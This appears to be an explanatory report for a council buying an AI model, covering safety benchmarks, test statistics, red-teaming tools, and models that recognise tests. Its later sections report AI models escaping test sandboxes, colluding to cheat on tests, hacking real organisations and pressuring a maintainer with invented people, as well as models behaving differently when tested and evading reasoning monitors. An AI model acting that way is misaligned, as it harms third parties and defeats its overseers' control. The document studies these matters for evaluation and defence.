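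HELM, from Stanford University, combines free testing software with public tables of results. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) tested 24 models on five benchmarks, which cover violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. One benchmark, XSTest, includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Anyone can read the tables without access to a model, but the 2024 results cover models such as Claude 3 Sonnet, which are too old to help a buyer now. HELM also hosts AIR-Bench 2024, which has 314 detailed risk categories drawn from government regulations and companies' own policies. A buyer can use it to see which kinds of request a listed model tends to refuse.

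MLCommons, an industry consortium, launched AILuminate in December 2024. It tests a system with prompts from 12 hazard categories and assigns one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent. MLCommons keeps the official prompts secret, so a vendor has to submit its system for testing. The council could ask its supplier whether it has a grade, and for which version. Most of the grades compare a system with a set of reference models, so they do not directly give a failure rate.

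Google's Responsible Generative AI Toolkit provides guidance and components for people who build with open models such as Google's Gemma. *Google Responsible AI Toolkit*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of tools, lists advice on setting content rules, methods for further training, a tool called LLM Comparator for evaluating models, and ready-made classifiers that screen for unsafe content. The training methods require a model whose internal settings the user can change. A council with a closed model could still use the classifiers and the advice on content rules.

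The council would learn less from running every suite than it might expect. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly they refused, how truthful they were, and how they handled harm that depends on context. For several benchmarks, about ten questions were enough to estimate a model's full score if software chose each question based on the model's earlier answers. This cut the cost of testing by 97 to 99%. The method could also detect when a provider had replaced the model behind a service, which would help the council if the change was unannounced.

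### What a clean result allows

Estimating a benchmark score from ten questions is very different from showing that a failure is rare. Even if the assistant gives no dangerous answers to all 300 held-out questions, its failure rate could still be well above zero.

If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The council can ask how high p could be before a clean run became a 5% fluke. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

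upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 tests the bound is 0.99%, so at 50,000 conversations a month the result is compatible with up to about 500 dangerous answers. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives a close approximation, here 1%, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound | Failures possible in 50,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
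| 100 | 3.0% | about 1,500 |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 500 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 150 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 5 |

As a rough guide, Anthropic suggests at least 100 distinct items for complex conversations and 1,000 for single questions. The table shows how much risk remains when a test of that size finds no failures. A single failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate considerably. With one failure in 300 items, the bound is 1.6%, or nearly 800 conversations a month.

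The formula holds only if each test is drawn independently from the questions residents will ask. Testers often break this condition by taking a few questions and having a language model reword them. If the 300 items are 30 questions, each worded in ten ways, and the assistant handles all ten versions of a question alike, the council has effectively run only 30 tests. The upper bound is then 9.5%, or about 4,750 conversations. In practice, results for the different versions will be only partly correlated. A standard approximation divides the number of items by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of versions of each question and r is the correlation between their results. With ten versions and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 items are equivalent to about 55 independent tests, and the bound is about 5%.

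The correlation can't be estimated from a run without failures, so the cautious choice is to count only distinct questions. Asking 300 questions ten times each helps to find unreliable answers, but the cautious count is still 300, not 3,000. When there are some failures to analyse, NIST recommends generalised linear mixed models as an additional statistical method, because they can account for differences in difficulty between questions. It tried them on results from 22 leading language models and found that in many cases they measured the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

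The choice of questions matters as much as their number. If the council takes all 300 from ordinary phone enquiries, the bound applies to ordinary enquiries and is weak evidence about conversations with residents in crisis, which may be one in a thousand. The council needs a separate set of crisis questions with its own bound.

### When the grader makes mistakes

So far the calculation has assumed a perfect grader. Suppose instead that 1% of the assistant's answers are failures, and that the grader catches 90% of failures and clears 98% of good answers. Out of 10,000 answers, 100 are failures, and the grader flags 90 of them. It also wrongly flags 2% of the 9,900 good answers, which is 198. That makes 288 flags, so the council sees a failure rate of 2.9%, almost three times the true one. More than two-thirds of the flags are false alarms.

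If the council knows how often the grader is wrong, it can work backwards:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (share of failures caught − false-alarm rate)

Here that is (0.0288 − 0.02) ÷ (0.90 − 0.02), which is 0.01, or 1%.

When failures are rare, a small error in the grader's estimated false-alarm rate can change the corrected figure a lot. If the false-alarm rate is 2.5%, the same 2.9% implies a true failure rate of 0.4%. If it is 1.5%, the true rate is 1.6%. To know the false-alarm rate to within about half a percentage point, staff would have to check the grader's verdicts on about 3,000 good answers. Reading every answer the grader flags is usually less work. Staff can then remove the false alarms by hand, and only the missed failures remain unknown.

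False alarms also make a run with no flags nearly impossible. This grader would flag about six of 300 answers from a perfect assistant. If staff read all six and find nothing wrong, the upper bound is 1.1% instead of 1%, because the grader misses a tenth of failures.

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes the same problem at MagicSchool, a company whose AI products serve millions of messages a month to teachers and pupils. Its automated graders monitor real use for safety, tone and teaching quality. Before the company changed them, only 0.6% of their flags were correct, so analysts spent nearly all their time on false alarms. The company made the rubrics less strict, chose the best grading model for each task, and ran some graders several times, counting a failure only if every run agreed. The share of correct flags rose to 49%.

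A unanimity rule can also let real failures through. If a grader catches 90% of failures and its mistakes are independent across runs, three runs would all catch the same failure only 73% of the time. Russell's team guarded against this with a second set of made-up answers containing extremely bad failures, and all 21 of its graders still caught every one. That is good evidence that the graders catch blatant failures, but weak evidence that they catch subtle ones, such as a savings limit that is out by £500. The council should plant some errors of that size in its own set.

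### What the score measures

Even a precise, well-graded score may not measure what the buyer needs to know. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, compares naming the capital of Laos from memory with picking it from London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. Both test geography, but the second is much easier. Similarly, a model that picks the right benefit from four options may not suggest it when a resident says only that she has stopped work to look after her father.

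The score can also reflect memory, because a model's training text may include the benchmark's questions and answers. GovTech considers this likely for RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 prompts, because developers have often used it in safety training. A model with web access may look up the answers during the test. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

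Testers usually guard against leaks by keeping test data secret. NIST has started a programme, AITE, that tests models on data they cannot have seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The programme will first cover models that handle both images and text. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that Canada's AI safety institute favours openness about methods but would withhold the most sensitive test data, partly to keep it out of training. The council's task is easier because its questions have not been published yet. It should keep them out of its tender documents and check that the model's provider will not train on them.

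Benchmarks also become less useful over time. Once every leading model scores close to the maximum, the remaining differences mostly reflect chance and faulty questions. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, was once a standard test of coding ability. In February 2026 OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value, according to a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress (*SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Epoch AI also reviews other benchmarks. In its October round, it graded one as verified and three as flawed, and lacked the information to judge four more, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

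Combining many benchmarks into one index reduces the effect of any one benchmark's flaws but hides differences between subjects. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down Epoch's own index. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but on software engineering alone, Fable led 167 to 164.

In October 2026, Epoch tested six models on 11 tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and applied the standards it expects of people. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, reported that the top two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. They suggest that models do better on benchmarks than on real work because benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, developers sometimes train models for the test, and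 many benchmarks are designed to compare new models with old ones instead of with people.

In November Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models, and a gap opened between the leading models' scores. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% when staff graded the work by hand, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. The two models roughly tie on Epoch's index, so a buyer who relied on it would have treated them as interchangeable. None of the six models tested reached the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

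This test covered one organisation's work and had so few tasks that two or three could account for much of the gap. The order is different on other tasks. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law, though they found it poor at software engineering. They deliberately left out government work to focus on the fields where the most advanced models are worth the most. Neither ranking therefore shows which model would explain housing benefit better.

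Public scores can still help the council draw up a shortlist. According to ExecutiveGov's summary of NIST's draft advice, benchmarks work best for tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable, and less well for tasks that are subjective, that change or that involve people. Questions about savings limits are suited to benchmarks until the rates change. Conversations with distressed residents are less suited to them, so people should grade more of those conversations.

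To choose between two shortlisted models, the council can put each into the complete assistant and ask both versions the same 300 questions. Suppose one version gets 90% right and the other 85%. If each had answered a different set of questions, the gap could easily be luck. Because both answered the same set, the council can look only at the questions that one version got right and the other got wrong. If the first version alone is right on 25 questions and the second alone on 10, two equally good versions would produce a split that uneven only about one time in 60.

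## Adversarial testing by people and by software

Red teaming tests how the council's assistant responds to people who keep trying different approaches, which a fixed set of questions cannot do. A prankster who fails to make the assistant misbehave will try something else, and a worried resident may rephrase her question until she gets the answer she hoped for.

Defences that stop known attacks can fail when attackers adapt and keep trying. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 12 proposed defences for language models. Some aim to stop users from getting harmful answers, and others aim to stop a model from obeying hostile instructions hidden in a document or web page. Most of the developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had usually tested against a fixed list of old attacks or against attack software not adapted to their defence.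 When Nasr's team adapted its attacks to each defence and kept trying, more than 90% succeeded against most of the 12. Against two of the defences, a benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

Nasr's team had plenty of computing power, so its 90% success rate doesn't predict how often pranksters would succeed on a council website. But buyers could learn very little from the near-zero scores about how the defences would hold up against a determined attacker. NIST recommends red-teaming competitions because attackers keep looking for new methods and tailor them to the target. A fixed suite is still better for comparing two versions of a system, and each failure that a red team finds can become a new item in the suite.

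### Running an exercise

The council first decides what the testers may attack. It gives them a copy of the complete assistant, with the real documents and filters but no connection to residents' records or the live phone line. The testers use the council's list of possible harms to decide what to look for.

Finding different kinds of harm requires testers with different expertise. A welfare rights adviser knows which family circumstances confuse people, and will notice when a fluent answer gets Guardian's Allowance wrong. A security specialist would probably miss that error but knows far more about getting round filters. Automated tools depend on such people too. One practitioner quoted in *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red teaming inside organisations, said that experts from each field have to supply the first examples for the software to build on.

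Testers who have only the public web page show what a resident could do. If they can also read the system prompt and the filter rules, they will find weaknesses faster, and their findings will matter if those details leak. The council could spend one day on each kind of test. It should set the testing time in advance, for example eight people for two days, because if a team stops when it runs out of ideas, nobody can tell how thoroughly it searched.

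Testers record every attempt, including the failures, along with the version of the assistant. Someone then rates how serious each finding is. Anthropic, which has published a draft scale for attacks on its own safeguards, says there is no agreed framework for rating the severity of such attacks, so the council will need its own scale. The council could base this on how badly the failure would hurt a resident, how reliably it recurs, and whether anyone would run into it by accident. A wrong savings limit given in reply to an ordinary question is more serious than a rude poem that a determined tester took an hour to elicit.

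After a repair, the testers try to get round it, because a filter that blocks only their earlier wording fixes very little. The council also reruns its harmless questions, because some repairs make a system much less useful for little added safety. In Nasr's tests, one filter cut the share of ordinary tasks that the model Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%, while the automated attack's success rate fell only from 100% to 90%.

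### How people and software compare

Crucible is a website where anyone can practise attacking language models. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts there by 1,674 people on 30 challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a secret. They judged which sessions were automated by the speed, volume and content of the messages. People who used any automation on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for people who worked only by hand.

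However, people were not assigned to the two methods, and those who can write attack software are probably more skilled. Software also made an average of 472.5 attempts per session, against 8 by hand. Successful manual attacks were quicker, taking a median of 1.5 minutes against 11.6 for software. Crucible could confirm a success automatically because the players were trying to find a known secret. Testing for bad advice about housing benefit with software requires a grader, which will make mistakes, so the software's advantage over manual testing will probably be smaller for the council.

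Nasr and colleagues compared people and software on the same 29 scenarios, in which the attacker had to use a hostile text to make an AI agent (a model that can take actions, such as sending email) do something its user had not asked for. The human results came from a contest that more than 500 people entered. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the software succeeded in 69% of them. But the software had only one run per scenario, with up to 800 tries, while the crowd had many chances. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the software. The council can hire a few testers but not a crowd, so these individual results are more relevant to its choice, and they show no clear winner.

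Software is much cheaper per attempt than human testers. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) produced successful attacks on an AI agent for an average of 10 cents or less each, and the first 500 covered all nine of its risk categories. That figure excludes the cost of having people check the findings. In *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026), only five of the 26 problems flagged in one three-minute run were real. In another of its experiments, changing one setting reduced the number of verified attacks from six to none.

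In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared their AI agent with ten professionals and six other agents in a conventional security test of a university network of about 8,000 machines. Their agent came second overall and cost $18 to $59 an hour to run, depending on the version, but it raised more false alarms than the professionals did.

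Software is weaker at inventing new attacks. Nasr's team noticed no completely new strategy in its automated search. Software that learns from its successes may also come to try a narrower range of attacks. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), the variety of an automated attacker's attempts fell by 37 to 39% in three training runs, although part of the fall reflected changes in the length of the attempts. Five hundred successful attacks may therefore exploit only a handful of weaknesses, so a report should count the distinct weaknesses.

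People can supply the variety. *Bridging the Scale Gap* (2026), on image-generating models, describes a method in which people write prompts that expose culturally specific harms and software then generates more prompts from theirs. At the council, an adviser might notice that the assistant mishandles a question involving parents who share custody, and software could then write 200 versions of it. Mulla and colleagues also recommend combining people and software. In their data, though, people who mixed the two on a challenge solved it 63% of the time, while those who used only automation solved it 77% of the time. This may be because people tended to switch methods when a challenge was giving them trouble.

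### Six tools

All six of these tools are free to use, though running them usually means paying for access to one or more models.

| Tool | What it automates | What it needs | Who is behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyRIT | Sends messages or whole conversations to a system, varies them and scores the replies | Python skills, a connection to the system, and usually a second model to write and grade attempts | Microsoft |
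| garak | Runs a library of known attacks, with automatic detectors for each kind of failure | Some command-line skill and a connection to the model | NVIDIA |
| promptfoo | Writes attacks to suit a described application, runs them and reports failures by type | A settings file that describes the application, and a connection to it | Promptfoo, a company that OpenAI agreed to buy in March 2026 |
| Giskard | Scans an application for weaknesses and writes test questions from its documents | Python skills, the documents, and a model to write and grade questions | Giskard, a French company that also sells a paid version |
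| CyberSecEval | Tests whether a model writes insecure code, helps with cyberattacks or obeys hostile text | A connection to the model and, for some tests, a second model as grader | Meta |
| Petri | Has one model try out risky situations on another, while a third scores the conversations | Short descriptions of the situations, and access to the extra models | Anthropic, which released it in October 2025 |

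Promptfoo and Giskard suit the council best because both can test a complete application. Giskard can generate questions from the council's guidance pages, while promptfoo requires less programming. garak is convenient for rechecking known weaknesses whenever the developer replaces the model, and PyRIT is for teams with a specialist who wants to design the attacks. CyberSecEval is mostly a fixed set of tests about code and hacking, which are outside the assistant's purpose. Petri tests for behaviour such as deceiving users, so it matters more to developers and to anyone whose system can act on its own.

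Most of these tools come from companies that also develop models, which creates a possible conflict of interest. Anyone can read the code, which reduces this concern, but a council testing an OpenAI model might not want to rely on promptfoo alone.

Both the failures and the passes that a tool reports need checking. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) used garak's detectors to score some of its attacks, but acknowledged that human evaluation would have been better and that some of the judgements need specialist knowledge. Tools can also fail to attack at all, because models with strong safety training sometimes refuse to write attacks on sensitive subjects such as self-harm, according to Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*. If a tool reports no failures on such a subject, the council should check the log to see whether the tool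 attempted any attacks.

### Why the number of attempts matters

If each attempt to make the assistant say something dangerous has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). A supplier could truthfully report that 99% of attacks fail, even though someone who tried 100 times would probably succeed.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success if each has a 1% chance | If each has a 0.1% chance |
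|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

The success rate per attempt can be far lower than the rate of eventual success. On Crucible, 1.97% of attempts succeeded, but people eventually solved 49% of the challenges they took on. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest with about 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successes, a rate of just over 3%. In a further test using a subset of the contest's material, the success rate came close to 100% for most models within ten queries.

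The calculation is only rough because real attempts are not independent. A message that a filter always blocks will fail 100 times out of 100, and a good tester learns from each failure.

Organisers also differ in how they count attempts. In the competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging. A success rate per submission will usually be higher than one per attempt, because people tend not to submit obvious failures. A supplier who quotes a success rate should therefore say what counted as an attempt, how many each tester made and what access the testers had.

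A red team's failure to find problems is weak evidence of safety. The upper bounds that the council can calculate from its test suite assume a random sample of residents' questions, and red teamers' attempts are far from random. The result also depends heavily on who is on the team. On Crucible's hardest challenge, 14 of 311 people succeeded. If a client had hired five of those people at random, there would have been a 79% chance that all five failed and the client received a clean report.

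A single alarming reply is also hard to interpret. If a tester gets a dangerous answer about self-harm on her 200th attempt, the council knows that the failure can happen, which is enough to block the launch under its own rule, but it doesn't yet know how common the failure is. Replaying the same conversation 50 times would show how reliably the failure recurs, and trying new conversations on the subject would show how widely it occurs. Neither test would give the rate among residents, which depends on how many of them write the way the tester did.

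Tests with automated attackers also need repeated runs. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) ran AI attackers 400 times against one deliberately weak computer system. One model broke in fully on 85% of its runs. Another did so on only 56% but took a different route almost every time, so it would reveal more of the system's weak points. The study recommends at least 30 runs of each set-up, though even 30 runs can reliably detect only large differences, such as 50% versus 86%.

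### When the test does the damage

Testing the council's assistant could cause small harms. A test message that reached the live phone line might delay a real caller, and a leaked log of successful attacks would help future attackers. The work can also distress testers who spend days reading abusive or suicidal messages. *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation* (Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues, 2026) treats testers' well-being as one of the main problems in expanding red teaming.

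The danger is far greater when the system under test can take actions. In July and August 2026, several organisations disclosed that models had attacked real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. The testers had switched off safeguards against misuse to measure what the models could do.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had got out of an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were looking for ways to cheat on a test. They had no direct internet access, but they found a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with code packages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

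The agents were supposed to work separately. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated their behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat, and about 700 joined the attack. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded assessing how well its safeguards worked. According to OpenAI, one of its teams had noticed message-board activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not know how significant the activity was. The agents had set up a new board by 8 July, and OpenAI's monitoring did not raise the alarm until 19 July.

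The disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which its Claude models broke into real organisations. Irregular, an outside testing firm, had built the tests. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the most serious case, the fictional target had the same name as a real website, and the model extracted passwords and reached a database of real records. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January.

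OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had also broken into a real website during an Irregular test. Meta disclosed on 5 August that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had compromised a real target, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026). Google later confirmed that Gemini had broken into three companies in tests that Irregular ran in May (Willison, 2026). Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces its customers' disclosures to a single test scenario and puts the frequency of such incidents below one in 10,000 advanced simulations. Anthropic, however, says its first three cases came from three different scenarios.

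The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. UK AISI's *Incident Report* found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

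By those figures, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), but that rate is a poor estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe the task had no permitted solution.

Anthropic's later work shows how misleading a single run can be. In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that its newest model had stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. But when Anthropic restarted the model from points in the same transcript, the model continued attacking in most reruns. In a simulation based on the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%.

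### Containment and monitoring

Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests, moved the riskiest to stronger isolation and added a live monitor. If a model tries to escape or unexpectedly reaches the internet, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also lists what it now asks of outside firms that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards:

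- Block internet access by default, and check the settings before every evaluation.
- Have the model look for ways out of the test environment first, under close supervision and with no internet connection.
- Confirm that each task has a solution, since agents tend to look elsewhere when it has none.
- Tell the model what it may and may not do. "You should not access the internet" still works as an instruction if someone has left the connection open, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false.
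- Watch each run as it happens, and stop it if the model goes out of bounds.

UK AISI now requires staff to justify any internet access, and is adding finer network controls and live monitoring. OpenAI is building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and using more computing power to monitor its models' written reasoning. Irregular disabled the faulty test and is expanding its manual review of what models do. It also recommends rechecking fictional company names before each run, because someone may have registered them since the last check.

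However, written reasoning can mislead a monitor. When Anthropic ran its new monitors on the old transcripts, the ones that block actions in real time caught the behaviour reliably. A monitor that reviews the reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Network monitoring does not depend on what the model writes about its actions. UK AISI discovered its incident because its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, and it stopped every run within an hour.

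The council's assistant can only answer questions, so it needs much less protection. Testers should use invented residents on their isolated copy, limit spending on automated attempts, and name a person who can stop the run. If the council later lets the assistant submit claims, the test copy should have only dummy accounts, and staff should confirm before each run that it cannot reach the real ones.

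## Replaying real use, and models that recognise a test

Suppose the council's assistant passes its 300 test questions and survives two days of red teaming. It could still do worse with residents, because the testers wrote either clear questions that a grader could mark or hostile ones meant to cause a failure. Few residents write like that. One might type only "help rent", and another might paste in a whole letter from their landlord.

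A language model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently. If it behaves better, the results make the system look safer than it is. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes an extreme case. BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure information on the web. In some runs, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers.

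### How testers detect evaluation awareness

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested four models that acted as research assistants inside an AI company and had chances to sabotage safety research. A second model played the human users and made up the results of the assistant's actions, using software built on Petri. The team then checked in three ways whether the models could tell that the scenarios were tests:

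- Another model searched the transcripts for any unprompted mention of a test, and people reviewed the passages it flagged.
- The testers showed a model two transcripts and asked which was more likely to come from a test. Guessing would be right half the time.
- The testers loaded a finished transcript into a model as if it were the model's own conversation, and asked whether it came from a test.

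The second and third checks need examples of real use. UK AISI had logs of its own staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. It also ran summaries of the same tasks through its test software, which gave it real and artificial versions of similar work. This helped to separate two possible signs of a test, an unrealistic environment and an unusual task.

On the ordinary tasks, the models could barely tell the two versions apart. The best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. UK AISI had worked hard on realism, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged UK AISI's software less test-like than the standard version of Petri in 74% of comparisons.

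The sabotage scenarios were much easier to spot as tests. The models often reasoned, correctly, that the situation was more sensitive than everyday work, and a more realistic environment cannot hide that. Souly and colleagues think such recognition may be unavoidable, but point out that it would distort the results less if the same task aroused the same suspicion in real use.

Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases without written reasoning and 36.3% with it. The early Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% and 17.1%. GPT-5 never mentioned one, but UK AISI could not read its full reasoning, so the zero is weak evidence. According to Forkast, Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol expressed awareness of a test in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. This drop is also hard to interpret, because the newer model may recognise tests less often or may only mention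 them less often.

UK AISI found no sabotage by any of the four models, but it acknowledges that its tests could miss a model that would commit sabotage only when highly confident of not getting caught. In its work on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) says it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because they might have learned to evade detection. It says that a traditional test before release cannot determine whether they have, and that doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

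### How recognition changes behaviour

A model can mention a test and still behave exactly as it otherwise would, so testers also need to measure how awareness of the test affects behaviour. Anthropic used tools that examine a model's internal workings and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 35% for its predecessor, Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

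Researchers can answer that more directly with experiments. The FAR.AI talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more, as one would expect if its suspicion had been restraining it.

Testers can also tell the model that it is in a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) added one line to the prompt, saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The rate for Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The result is very tentative, as peralice says, and comes from one added line in one environment.

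In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI studied long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models behaved safely less often in the tests than in comparable decisions in real use, the opposite of the usual worry that models behave more safely when tested.

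Telling a model what the evaluation was for moved its score substantially, in one direction when the researchers stated the correct objective and in the other when they stated a wrong one. Telling it only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. The gap between tests and real use was also widest for the models that most often misstated the objective. For example, an agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would have heeded in real use. METR likewise believes that the wording of a task can change how often a model cheats.

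A test score can therefore be too high or too low, and removing the word "test" from a prompt will not correct it. Testers need realistic prompts taken from real use.

### Replaying conversations with a new model

OpenAI's method for this is deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Take recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and pick users' messages at random. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete the rest.
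2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Use an automated audit to search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour and grade the replies. The share that fail is the forecast for real use.
5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the rates.

Suppose someone asked ChatGPT three questions about a dispute with a landlord. If the random draw picks the third question, the new model receives the first two questions, the old model's answers to them, and the third question. It then writes its own answer to the third.

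Common requests appear in the sample about as often as they do in real use, and testers don't have to guess in advance what might go wrong. The replayed conversations also contain few signs of a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replays and 5.4% of real conversations as tests, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The model classified almost all runs from traditional tests as tests, mostly from obvious cues such as exam-style questions.

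Williams and colleagues also counted "metagaming", which OpenAI defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario. It occurred in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62 to 76% of runs in two groups of alignment tests, while the rate in replays was far closer to that in real conversations.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI puts the median error at a factor of 1.5, so half of the forecasts were off by more than that. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000 replies, a forecast off by a factor of 1.5 would be 15 or 6.7.

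Some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 show how much the accuracy varied. The rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning doubts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
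| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row is the method's best result. Invented tool results became three times as common, and the replays predicted it almost exactly.

The paper's headline figure of 92% accuracy comes from 13 cases in which the rate of some kind of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. The replays correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them. OpenAI's older test, which uses difficult prompts that had caused failures before, got seven right. With smaller changes included, the replays got 20 of 27 right and the older test got 16. For large changes across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, the replays were right 84% of the time.

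A simpler method, which assumes that a new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one, did better than the difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, the replays were more accurate than this method on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but no more accurate on average. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 for 11 of the 20 kinds, and the replays were more accurate on eight of those. Developers most need to know about changes this large, but they can only identify them for certain after the release.

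The order of events also weakens the evidence a little. OpenAI registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts before the release. After the release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the real results, it improved the method and revised the forecasts. After seeing the results, the team found two mistakes in the figures it was comparing the replays with, and correcting them made the replays look less impressive. Williams and colleagues say that the replays' advantage over the difficult prompts should therefore not count as confirmed. The team made all its forecasts for earlier releases in hindsight.

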